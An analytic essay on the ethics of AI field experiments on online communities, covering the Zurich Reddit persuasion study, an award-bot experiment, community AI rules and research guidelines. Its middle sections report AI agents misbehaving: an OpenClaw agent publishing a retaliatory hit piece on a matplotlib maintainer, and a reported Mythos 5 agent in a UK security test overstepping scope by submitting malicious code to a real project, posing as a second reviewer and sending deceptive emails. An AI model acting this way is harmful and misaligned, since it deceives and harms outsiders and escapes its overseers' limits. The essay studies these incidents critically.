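Nobody seems to have measured the damage. A researcher could search the forum's archive for the months before and after 26 April 2025 and count accusations that a commenter was a bot, personal stories, and deltas awarded to comments containing such stories. Any change would be hard to attribute to the experiment alone, because people were becoming more suspicious of AI-written text everywhere. Forums without such an experiment could serve as a comparison if their members had not read the same news.

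It is also unclear whether the experiment or its disclosure did the harm. Members lost trust when they learned about the experiment, so secrecy would have spared them that distress, but it would also have left them relying on fabricated testimony and denied them any chance to object. The moderators feared that publishing the results would encourage other researchers to run similar experiments. Scholars worried that the uproar would harm colleagues who study AI's influence by conventional means. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research notes that companies have cited earlier scandals when restricting independent research, while continuing to experiment on their own users.

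Facebook's study of emotions caused an outcry in 2014. For one week in 2012, Facebook had shown some users more positive or more negative posts from their friends to see whether this affected what they wrote, and found a slight effect. Facebook later admitted that it had gone about the study the wrong way. It had not asked for specific consent, but the posts it rearranged came from real people. Casey Fiesler, who studies the ethics of online communities at the University of Colorado, told The Atlantic that the Reddit experiment "felt a lot more personal".

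The Linux case is closer in one respect, because the researchers targeted a community's own safeguards. In 2021, University of Minnesota researchers submitted code with hidden flaws to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to see whether the volunteers who review changes would catch them. According to Sen and colleagues, the researchers did not tell the maintainers or get proper approval first, and the case led to calls for new ethics rules in computer science. In both cases, the researchers exploited the good faith that volunteers' work depends on.

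### Would American rules have allowed a waiver?

Swiss law left much of the Zurich study to the judgement of the university and the team. The Human Research Act covers research on diseases and on the structure and function of the human body, so an experiment on debating probably fell outside it. But data protection law applies to personal information whatever the research topic. The canton of Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the apparent profiling. She had not opened a formal investigation because she first had to find out whether the university or individual researchers were responsible.

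The American federal conditions for waiving consent are still a useful test, and a study must meet all that apply to it.

The research must carry no more than minimal risk, roughly the level people meet in everyday life. The procedure should have failed this condition because it let a model present invented traumatic experiences to readers about whom it had almost no information, or only their posting history. Members of a debating forum do meet rude, misleading and emotional comments every day, and some of the AI's comments were trivial, such as one defending the chicken sold by the retailer Costco. But a board approves a procedure before it knows what the comments will contain, so it has to judge what the procedure allows.

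A waiver also requires that the research be impracticable without it. The team's case is strongest on this condition, because asking each poster for consent just before an AI replied would have ruined the comparison. But the team could have invited members to join a study lasting several months in which some replies might come from AI. If one in a thousand of the forum's 3.8 million members had joined, the study would have had 3,800 participants. Volunteers might have been warier or more argumentative than other members, and it is debatable whether that would have made the research impracticable or only less realistic.

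If the researchers use identifiable private information, they must also show that they could not practicably do the work without the identifying details. A board might decide that posts on an open forum are not private, in which case this condition would not apply. If it does apply, the generic comments easily meet it because they drew only on the post. The personalised comments needed each person's history, but researchers can study personalisation with details that volunteers supply.

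The waiver of consent must not harm the subjects' rights and welfare. Members had joined a forum whose rules banned undisclosed AI, and the waiver would have removed their chance to refuse both the AI's replies and the profiling. Whether a forum rule creates a right is debatable. The experiment does badly on welfare because it could have distressed survivors of abuse.

Finally, subjects should receive further information afterwards whenever appropriate. The researchers planned a disclosure and deserve some credit for coming forward. Members heard about the experiment 40 days later, partly because the moderators were waiting for the university. Hurst would also have required the researchers to let people withdraw their data. The team eventually gave up the whole dataset, but only after the outcry.

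A waiver of consent requires every condition to be met, and the experiment probably failed the risk condition. A more cautious version with no invented experiences, no profiling and the moderators' agreement might have passed. Hurst similarly told Horizons that she would have required the moderators' authorisation and a debriefing, but admitted that she might not have foreseen the AI posing as an abuse victim. An ethics committee could make such oversights less likely by asking for a few hundred sample comments before it decides.

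### Awards from declared bots and apparent humans

In April 2025, the month the Zurich experiment became public, a different team began another Reddit experiment without informed consent. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a small compliment changes people's behavior, and whether it matters if the compliment comes from a bot.

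The team used software to give awards to posts and comments in 12 subreddits on subjects such as personal finance, books and travel. Each award was a badge worth one dollar that other users could see, and it came with a short private message to the recipient. Some awards came from an account that introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop", and others from an account that looked human and described itself as a longtime fan. The message either praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. The team randomly assigned 2,442 posts and comments to nine conditions, which were the eight combinations of account and reason, plus a control group that received nothing.

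Award recipients were more likely to reply to the apparent human than to the bot. The awards otherwise had very little effect. None of the eight kinds of award led recipients to post more than the control group over the next 12 hours. Recipients of the bot's lottery award seemed to post less often (p = 0.027) and write fewer words in total (p = 0.009).

Even that result is doubtful. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the award had no effect, and the team made many comparisons. If each of the eight awards had a 5% chance of producing a false alarm on one measure, and these chances were independent, the chance of at least one would be

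1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for multiple comparisons but reported uncorrected figures. Correcting for these eight comparisons alone would lower the significance threshold to 0.05 / 8, or 0.00625, and the smallest p-value was 0.009. The experiment is best read as finding no clear effect on activity.

The London School of Economics gave ethical approval. Oda and colleagues justify the lack of consent by the need for realistic interventions. To keep the risk low, they avoided forums about politics, mental health and self-help, then used word lists and GPT-4 to screen out posts on sensitive subjects. They decided against collecting more data because the awards did not appear to benefit anyone. An undeserved compliment on a post about saving money is far less serious than a false account of rape, so their experiment would be much more likely to meet the condition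 on minimal risk.

The experiment by Oda and colleagues did share some of the same faults. The "human" accounts ran on the same automatic procedure as the bots, and the praise was assigned at random, so an account could praise a post's logic however good or bad it was. The researchers call this a mild form of deception. Of the eight messages, the bot's lottery message was the most honest. The researchers also downloaded recipients' activity histories, but to measure changes in behaviour, not to infer who the recipients were.

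The team also followed only some of the platform's rules. The bot identified itself as a bot, as is customary on Reddit, but Reddit had stopped letting outside software give awards automatically. The team got around this with a program that operated a web browser as a person would. About six months in, two of the human-looking accounts were shadow-banned. The paper's discussion of ethics covers consent, deception and access to Reddit, but not permission from the moderators of the 12 subreddits.

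The planned debriefing is the weakest part. Oda and colleagues say that private messages would not work because Reddit users read so much that they are unlikely to remember the award. Instead, they plan to describe the experiment in a post on r/all, which gathers popular posts from across the site, once the study is published. Most recipients would probably never see that post. The team had already sent automatic messages to more than 2,100 people, and a second message linking to the post that won the award would have reminded them.

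## Open-source maintainers contacted by AI agents

In two incidents in 2026, AI agents attacked or deceived volunteers who maintain open-source software. Nobody had planned to study these volunteers, whereas the Zurich researchers knew they were experimenting on people. Both incidents took place largely on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change to a project's code by opening a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. The discussion is usually public.

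### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, describes a surge of poor contributions from coding agents. The project therefore requires a human to be involved in any new code and to show that they understand it.

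On 10 February an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make part of matplotlib faster. According to Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), it first replaced all 52 uses of one function across 20 files, and the change failed the project's automatic checks almost immediately. It then reduced the change to three places and claimed a 36% speedup. Shambaugh closed the pull request, explaining that Rathbun was an AI agent, according to its website, and that "this issue is intended for human contributors". About 30 minutes later, the agent replied with a link to an article about Shambaugh's "gatekeeping behavior" and the words "Judge the code, not the coder." The blogger DeepakNess reproduced both comments.

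The agent also published a log, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026). According to the log, the agent searched Shambaugh's record of contributions, found that matplotlib had accepted a 25% speedup from him, and accused him of hypocrisy. In the log, the agent calls the article a "counterattack" and lists "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons learned. A language model wrote this account after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, and the public thread is better evidence of what the agent did.

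The agent was right that nobody had reviewed its code before rejecting it. In the blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer, Shambaugh, explains that he had written up the task for beginners, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. Teaching an agent would have wasted that effort. The maintainers later decided that the speedup from the change depended too much on the machine running the code and was not worth accepting from anyone.

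Shambaugh has the impression that a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had linked to its article rather than to his account or the full thread. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error.

### What the operator disclosed and destroyed

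The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator calls the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had instructions to find and fix bugs and to blog about its work. It switched between models from several companies. When it reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

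The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. In the denial, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say", almost certainly leaving out a "not", and nobody can check the statement against the actual messages.

The operator also released the agent's personality file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions included supporting free speech, not standing down when the agent was right and, in cruder words, not being unpleasant. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared.

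Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. Part of his evidence is that GitHub's timestamps show the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. A person is unlikely to have typed all of it. But as on Moltbook, timing cannot show who chose the content, because one message from the operator during those eight hours would have left the same pattern.

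Shambaugh thinks it matters little whether someone directed the attack, since targeted harassment now takes little effort either way. That is true for potential targets, but the difference matters a great deal for alignment research, as it did with the hostile manifesto on Moltbook. Only an undirected attack would show that an agent assigned to fix code had by itself turned on a person who got in its way.

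The operator had the records that could have settled the question. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, leaving its internal files "unrecoverable". Shambaugh had asked the operator to shut the agent down, which did not require destroying the records. He had also asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record.

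There is also no published count of uneventful contacts. Shambaugh called closing the request "routine", so maintainers were evidently turning away other agents without being attacked. Rathbun went on submitting code to other projects, and Shambaugh knows of no second attack. Without a count of rejections, the rate of attacks is unknown, and one in ten would mean something very different from one in ten thousand.

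### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had that count for its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in late July. In each run, an agent tried to solve a challenge on a simulated computer network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse in cyberattacks. It found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs:

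| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. These percentages are hard to generalise, even to further runs of the same test, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent, and some of the others did not involve contacting anyone.

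In that effort, a Mythos 5 agent mistook a real developer's project for part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), drawing on Reuters, identifies the bystander who intervened as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. He warned the maintainer in the public thread. The agent denied everything and used a second account to pose as a reviewer who had found the code helpful. Demir did not know he was arguing with AI and began to doubt his conclusion. He tested the code in isolation and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer closed the request. The agent had also sent deceptive emails to the maintainer and another developer.

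AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI stopped the runs within an hour.

The thread alone would have misled a later researcher because it showed two users disagreeing with Demir, one of them apparently independent. A summary of the model's reasoning, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows that the agent planned the timing of the second account's comment so that it would not look coordinated. In the matplotlib case, no comparable record of the agent's reasoning or its operator's messages survives.

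Even with complete logs, it was unclear whether the agent understood that its targets were real. In one passage quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), the model concluded that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet it seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. To investigate this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues rebuilt the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

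Anthropic ran its own replays from a particular point in the transcript. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The 83% applies only once a run has reached that point, so it is compatible with the 21% above.

### A deployment and a test as evidence

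The matplotlib incident has the higher ecological validity because someone gave an agent an ordinary job and a fairly mild personality file, then let it work on real projects. But too much of the record is missing to confidently attribute the attack to the model, the personality file or the operator.

AISI knew which models were running, what they had been told and how many runs passed without trouble, and it could repeat the situation. But its conditions were further from normal use, because the task was to break into a system and the filters that normally accompany these models were off. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task could not be solved within the rules. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Agents overstepped even in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so these conditions do not fully explain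 the behaviour. AISI still says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is outside testing.

Almost everything known about the test also comes from AISI, which ran it. AISI said it intended to have METR, an independent evaluator, review the incident, but it declined interview requests from Scientific American. Demir, who is outside AISI, confirms the public part of the incident.

Researchers could learn more about the first incident by using the method of the second. Scripted maintainers on a private copy of GitHub could reject code from several models, each run first with Rathbun's published personality file and then with OpenClaw's default one. This would show how readily a model attacks a maintainer without anyone telling it to, though it could not establish what happened in February.

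### What evaluators owe outsiders

Neither Shambaugh nor Demir had agreed to take part in anything. Ethics review would probably not have helped Demir, because reviewers examine how a plan would affect participants, and a plan to test software against a simulated network has no participants. AISI could not have asked for his consent either, because nobody there knew which project an agent would mistake for part of the test. The researchers who sent flawed patches to Linux, by contrast, had picked their targets and could have approached them first. Evaluators who cannot predict whom an agent will contact have to prevent it from contacting anyone.

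Both agents ran on isolated machines, which protected the people running them but not the strangers the agents contacted. Rathbun's operator had kept the agent away from personal data. AISI had isolated its test machines from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out. In each case, the agent reached strangers through internet access that the people running it had deliberately provided.

AISI had given agents internet access so they could download tools, which does not require creating accounts or sending email. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to these exercises, along with live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended. Staff will also have to justify internet access each time. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) accepts that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

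The argument for giving agents open internet access is that it makes evaluations more realistic, since a human attacker would have the internet too. A model that recognises a replica might also attack only because it thinks nobody can be hurt. But Mythos 5 concluded on poor grounds that nobody could be hurt when real people were involved. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Evaluators who follow this advice lose much less by keeping an agent inside a replica.

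When containment fails, the people affected need to be told quickly and individually what happened, including which accounts were automated and whether they may have received anything harmful. AISI published its report a week after discovering the incident, and by then it had notified GitHub and worked with it to alert the users the agents had contacted. This is a form of debriefing for people who never joined a study, and it mattered to someone like Demir, who had started to distrust his own judgement because two strangers contradicted him. Shambaugh had to investigate his attacker himself. He recognised the article as an agent's output because he already knew how OpenClaw worked, but another maintainer might have thought an obsessive person had written it and could come to their home.

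Repair is harder to define. AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left behind, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. That finding covers damage such as compromised systems, but not the unpaid work of a student who checked malicious code and so provided the safeguard that the test lacked. Cleaning up also removes evidence from the public archive, so evaluators should keep a copy for independent reviewers and the people affected. By contrast, Rathbun's operator left the attack online after the agent had apologised for it, and later deleted the files that might have explained it.

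AISI's disclosure was much better than the operator's. AISI reported the uneventful runs and its own mistakes. It did not name Demir or the project, which left him free to decide whether to speak to the press. AISI has also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations, according to iTnews. That search was necessary because an agent could have contacted outsiders in an earlier test without setting off an alarm.

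An anonymous hobbyist faces little pressure to do any of this. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable, make their operators liable and require platforms to trace who owns them. Platforms could do this without publishing owners' names. If GitHub had known who ran the agent Rathbun, it could have told the operator on the first day that Shambaugh wanted it stopped.

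## Asking a community first

Researchers can ask an established community for permission beforehand, which they can't do with strangers whom an agent contacts by chance. But the community's answer means little if one person can overrule it.

Members of a Discord server for gay gamers voted to restrict Anthropic's Claude to its own channel. Jason Clinton, a moderator of the server and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, overrode them, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Exec Forces AI Chatbot on Gay Discord Community, Members Flee*. After launching the bot, he said, "We're bringing a new kind of sentience into existence."

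Clinton denied ignoring the vote. He said that giving Claude access to every channel honoured it, because the vote had led to changes. He said the aim was to satisfy everyone's preferences, which meant that "the mob doesn't get to rule". Although a majority can treat a minority unfairly, the option that won the vote already catered to both sides, since people who wanted to talk to Claude could have gone to its channel and everyone else could have avoided it.

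Members who spoke anonymously to 404 Media said that a once vibrant server had become a ghost town, and blamed both the chatbot and Clinton's behaviour after the launch. This was a deployment, not a study, and the claim that it emptied the server rests on their testimony. People angry enough to talk to a reporter may also have been the most likely to leave. Someone with access to the server could check the claim by counting weekly messages and active members before the launch, between the launch and the override, and after the override. Those counts would also help separate the two causes that members named, because people who left over the override might have tolerated a chatbot whose limits they had chosen.

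### Written rules about AI

Communities more often state their wishes in written rules. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024), in *AI Rules?*, collected the rules of more than 300,000 public subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024. To measure change, they compared the 227,737 English-language subreddits that appeared in both collections:

| Subreddits | With AI rules, July 2023 | With AI rules, November 2024 |
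|---|---|---|
| All | 1,348 (0.6%) | 2,808 (1.2%) |
| Largest 1% by subscribers | 192 (8.4%) | 390 (17.1%) |

A language model did the sorting, and after several rounds of corrections its labels closely matched human ones. But even a small error rate matters when so few subreddits are flagged. If the model had wrongly flagged 1% of the roughly 72,000 subreddits that had any rules in 2024, about 700 of the 2,808 it flagged would be mistakes. The same error rate would have inflated the 2023 figure by almost as much, so the increase is more reliable than either total.

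In a larger set of 4,458 AI rules from 2024, 55% were outright bans, 24% were bans with exceptions and 18% required people to disclose their use of AI. Almost half of the rules were about images. Art and celebrity forums accounted for about a third of the subreddits with AI rules but only 6% of those without. The most common concerns were about quality and authenticity.

Forums for social support were less likely than others to have an AI rule, but their members may still object to AI. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that close-knit communities may rely on informal norms rather than an explicit rule. For example, r/introverts had no AI rule, but its rules stressed "authentic connections", which an undisclosed chatbot would undermine. A researcher who checked only for explicit bans would conclude that the forum allowed AI accounts.

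The count also leaves out general bans on bots. The rules of r/MealPrepSunday, a forum about cooking meals in advance, excluded all bots except those of exceptional value. Lloyd and colleagues did not treat this as an AI rule because not all bots use AI. That is reasonable in a study of AI-generated content, but an AI agent posting there would still break the rule. The table therefore probably understates how many communities would turn away an AI agent.

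Nobody seems to have repeated the count since November 2024, but later research shows more of how the rules vary. In their study of artists, Liu and colleagues found creative subreddits that banned AI images and others that limited each member to one a week. r/aianimeart accepts only AI-generated work, and r/aiArt forbids members from questioning whether an image was made with AI. Some subreddits had no explicit rule.

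A community can also want one automated account and reject others. On r/RealOrAI, members judge together whether images, videos and audio clips are genuine. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) reports that the forum prohibits AI-generated text in comments but introduced its own bot in May 2025, and that 92.4% of the forum's 7,945 posts date from after the bot's introduction. The forum also prohibits commercial data collection, but its rule leaves unclear whether academic researchers may collect posts.

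Communities must also be able to enforce their rules. In April 2025, *Dataset reveals how Reddit communities are adapting to AI* (Stanley, 2025) quoted Travis Lloyd asking whether communities had the tools to do so effectively and fairly. The next day, members of r/ChangeMyView learned that the covert experiment had been breaking their rule on AI for months. Lloyd wants platforms to let each community choose its own policy and to explore tools that help moderators detect AI.

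### Research guidelines

A rule about AI images does not tell a researcher whether the community would accept a study. Two subreddits have therefore published separate guidelines for research: r/ChangeMyView and r/AskHistorians, a heavily moderated forum for questions about history. Zent and colleagues describe the guidelines as covering three matters:

- the community's values, which researchers should put first;
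- permission to scrape data, meaning to copy posts automatically in bulk;
- the privacy that members can expect.

On r/ChangeMyView, moderators also review a project before it begins. Zent and colleagues went through this review for their position paper, even though the paper involved no contact with members and no data from them. They told the moderators what they intended to argue, explained which parts did and did not support the moderators' aims, and showed them the hypothetical examples. They also avoided quoting members. This is little work compared with building software to post hundreds of comments, as the Zurich team did.

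Such guidelines record community permission, meaning that a community's moderators or members have agreed, through its own rules, that a study or an AI system may enter. Informed consent has to come from each participant, so Zent and colleagues go too far when they say that the guidelines effectively encode consent. Someone who has posted on r/ChangeMyView for ten years without opening the research page has not agreed to anything on it. Published guidelines do give members a chance to object before a study starts.

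Some communities have used their rules to refuse research requests. The moderators of r/BipolarReddit announced in 2020 that they would no longer allow studies and surveys, and r/adhd_anxiety stopped accepting surveys in 2023. Zent and colleagues attribute such rules to research burnout. Both forums are about mental health, a subject researchers have many questions about, and members may be tired of answering them.

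### Communities as research partners

Zent and colleagues propose that researchers not only ask a community's permission but also have its members help test AI models, find faults in them and decide how to use them. Efforts to involve the public in designing AI often struggle because they are slow to start, a few recruits cannot settle disagreements for everyone else, and participants get little in return. The proposal has a part that addresses each of these problems.

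Researchers begin by reading what the community has already written, such as its rules, newcomer guides and old feature requests. This lets them make early design decisions without asking volunteers to explain the forum again. The documents will rarely settle every decision, but they should make the first conversation with the community more useful.

Members then discuss the model's behavior wherever they normally discuss how the community is run. Zent and colleagues imagine this on Project Sidewalk, whose volunteers identify obstacles for pedestrians in street images. In their scenario, an AI assistant rates the severity of each obstacle, and some volunteers keep changing its ratings for uneven pavements. Researchers open a thread about the disagreement and learn that severity depends on which mobility device a person uses. The researchers propose giving each obstacle several ratings, and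 members discuss how to display them.

Finally, the community revises its shared documents as people's understanding changes, and the researchers update the model to match. Members keep the improved guide even if the researchers leave and the model goes out of date. This is the proposal's answer to the complaint that researchers take from communities without giving anything back.

The longest example, also hypothetical, is set on r/ChangeMyView, where researchers want to build a model that judges the quality of arguments. They use examples of good and bad argument from the forum's wiki to create a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal calculations in a chosen direction without retraining it. The model then reasons in terms that members already use. On stored threads, it is only slightly more accurate than an ordinary model that reasons step by step. The gains are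 larger once members start using it, because they can follow its reasoning and correct the step that went wrong.

Later, the researchers want the model to recognise whether an argument suits its audience, something that experienced members do well but have never written down. They test the model against old deltas and find that its judgements often differ from posters' decisions. There are three possible reasons:

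- Successful commenters adapt to individual posters in ways the wiki does not mention, so members should add them.
- The wiki is out of date, so members should revise it.
- The old deltas reflect a bias, in which case the right response depends on the bias.

The researchers cannot tell these explanations apart using the numbers alone, so they look for features common to the posts that the model misjudged and show members examples. Members discuss the examples and work out when appeals to authority, popularity or emotion are effective. They add their conclusions to the wiki, and the researchers use the new text to update the steering vector, which takes much less computation than retraining the model.

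Every improvement in this example is assumed. Nobody has built the model, and the members in the example are unusually willing to explain themselves. The best real evidence comes from Wikipedia, where editors have spent years selecting data, building models and checking the output of software that rates the quality of edits. Their work shows that such partnerships can last, but Wikipedia is exceptionally well organised, and rating edits is a narrower task than judging arguments.

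Once members can read on the wiki which emotional appeals work, they may use them more often, and posters may learn to resist them. If the model's accuracy then falls, the researchers will not know whether the model has got worse or the forum has changed. The Wikipedia cases may have the same problem. The researchers could test every version of the model on a fixed set of older threads, and use new threads to track changes in the forum.

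For research on deployed systems, though, a partnership of this kind could provide information missing from ordinary forum posts. The researchers would know which version of the model was running and what its instructions were. They could also record every judgement it made, including those nobody complained about, and so calculate how often members thought it was wrong.

### The r/worldnews experiment

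A field experiment had already shown that researchers could work with moderators. *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news* (Matias, 2023) tested whether asking people to check facts would change how Reddit's algorithm ranked articles on r/worldnews, which had more than 14 million subscribers. The system was a news feed that reacts to its users, not a language model, and the researcher had no access to its internal workings.

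During six weeks in the autumn of 2016, members submitted an average of 914 articles a day. About 2.4% of them, or 22 a day, came from sites that readers often reported as inaccurate or sensational. The moderators compiled a list of these sites, which included the Daily Mail, the Sun and the New York Post. When someone submitted an article from a listed site, software called CivilServant randomly assigned the discussion to one of three conditions. In the first, a message at the top asked readers to check the article and post links to evidence. In the second, the message also suggested that readers consider voting the article down. In the third, the control, there was no message. The software recorded each article's score and position every four minutes.

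Matias analysed 1,104 discussions and found the following:

| Condition | Average comments per discussion | Vote score compared with control | Rank compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 61 | – | – |
| Request to check facts | 12 | Lower | Up to 25 places lower |
| Request to check facts and consider voting down | 22 | Lower | No detectable difference |

Both messages made each comment more likely to contain a link. Matias estimates that asking for fact-checks could add 27 comments with links to the 494 that the forum received each day on articles from these sites. The estimate seems to assume the number of comments would stay the same. Discussions with a request had far fewer comments, so the total number of links may have grown by less than 27 or even fallen.

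The effect on the algorithm was the opposite of what Matias and the community had expected. They thought fact-checking would produce more comments, which the algorithm would wrongly treat as a sign of popularity. Matias had preregistered this prediction and an analysis, which found no clear effect of either message (p = 0.079 and p = 0.187). The analysis probably missed the effect because it ignored competition between articles in the same ranking, where one article rises when another falls.

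A further analysis that allowed for this competition produced the drop of 25 places, out of 300, when the effect was largest, shortly after the first hour. Reddit's first page usually showed fewer than ten articles, so a drop of that size would hide an article from most readers. But Matias had not registered this exploratory analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. The experiment also does not show that suggesting a downvote cancelled the effect, because the difference between the two messages could also have been due to chance.

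Matias says he also sought the community's consent, and received it, because the ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had waived informed consent. The hypothesis came out of several months of conversations with dozens of community leaders, and the moderators gave CivilServant the same access they had. Unlike the Zurich team, Matias had partners who could have stopped the experiment.

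Most of the 14 million subscribers cannot have taken part in those conversations. The risk to them was small, because the message openly asked for something they could ignore. People who submitted the articles had more at stake, since fewer readers would see their posts. A committee would probably still judge that acceptable. The experiment probably could not have been run by recruiting readers one at a time, because readers share a single ranking, and those who refused would still have seen articles whose positions the experiment had changed.

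### Whether moderators speak for members

The Discord dispute suggests that a moderator's agreement is not enough. Clinton was a moderator, so a researcher who needed only one moderator's permission could have relied on his. A moderator whose employer makes the product should not decide alone, and where members have voted, researchers should do only what the vote allows.

Zent and colleagues acknowledge that communities do not always write their rules democratically, but argue that rules can also be legitimate if members can challenge them or if trusted guardians protect the community's goals. A researcher can check the first condition by looking for rules that changed after members objected. On r/ChangeMyView, members can propose improvements in a separate forum, r/ideasforcmv. Trust in guardians is harder to judge from outside. A researcher who had spoken only to Clinton might have thought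 the Discord server's members were content.

Even an open discussion can mislead. Suppose that a forum has 20,000 members, that 300 join a thread about a proposed study, and that 180 of them say they support it. That is 60% of the participants but only 0.9% of the members. The 19,700 who didn't join the thread may be content, indifferent, away, or reluctant to argue with people who post every day.

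Zent and colleagues largely accept this criticism. They say no easy form of participation will produce justice, which requires long partnerships where people can seek a remedy when something goes wrong. In the meantime, they recommend that researchers pursue goals the community regards as fair, such as better representation of women on Wikipedia. This does little for members whom the community overlooks. Researchers could supplement the thread with a private poll of randomly chosen accounts that had posted in the past year, which would reach occasional posters but not people who only read.

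Asking also takes up members' time. One objection to the proposal is that researchers could use members' care for their community as an excuse not to pay them. Zent and colleagues agree that participation is work and that researchers should pay for it when appropriate. They suggest that researchers could also offer further rewards to members who use the findings to improve a guide or another shared resource. Paying moderators could cause problems if they are deciding on everyone's behalf.

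### Refusals and questions that need concealment

A community that knows about a study may behave differently because of it. This matters less for the proposal by Zent and colleagues than for most research on deployed systems, because they want members' considered judgements. The problem is harder for a researcher who wants to see how a chatbot copes with ordinary conversation, since members who know it is being tested may try to trick it. The researcher can partly solve this by asking the community to agree to a study that will run at some point in the coming year, without announcing the dates or the threads. People are unlikely to stay on their guard for that long, though some may leave or post less.

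Communities asked for permission must be able to refuse. Zent and colleagues accept that some will decline because of bad experiences or because the risks seem too high, and say that real collaboration gives them the power to do so. But the communities that agree may be quite unlike those that refuse. If art forums that ban AI refuse and forums for AI enthusiasts agree, the results will mostly describe people who already like the technology. Researchers should therefore report how many communities they approached and how many refused, as they would report the response rate for a survey.

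Another objection is that a single community is too small to matter for models that millions of people use. Zent and colleagues point out that Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied about 6.5% of the initial training text for one version of Meta's Llama. That share is a good reason to listen to such communities, but it doesn't show that a lesson learned on one forum applies elsewhere. Zent and colleagues concede that combining lessons from different communities is difficult, because one might express its preferences as principles and another as examples.

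The most serious limit is on research that requires deception. Zent and colleagues say that online communities typically do not permit it, and they accept that this rules out some questions. They consider tests of whether people can tell a machine from a human increasingly uninformative, and recommend studying how people detect AI-generated content instead. A forum such as r/RealOrAI suits this research because its members joined to do that. For other research that existing communities would not accept, they mention building new communities, as researchers did with the film recommendation site MovieLens. Such a site has less ecological validity, because people who join to take part in research may not behave like people who came to argue or make friends.

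Members could agree to be deceived for a while. A forum might vote to allow a few undisclosed AI accounts for six months, with limits on what they could claim about themselves and a full debriefing afterwards. Members would then be watching for AI, so the study could not show how well such accounts pass unnoticed on a forum that forbids them. Researchers can study that question without deceiving anyone further by examining covert accounts that platforms have already caught, but this leaves out the accounts that were good enough to escape detection.
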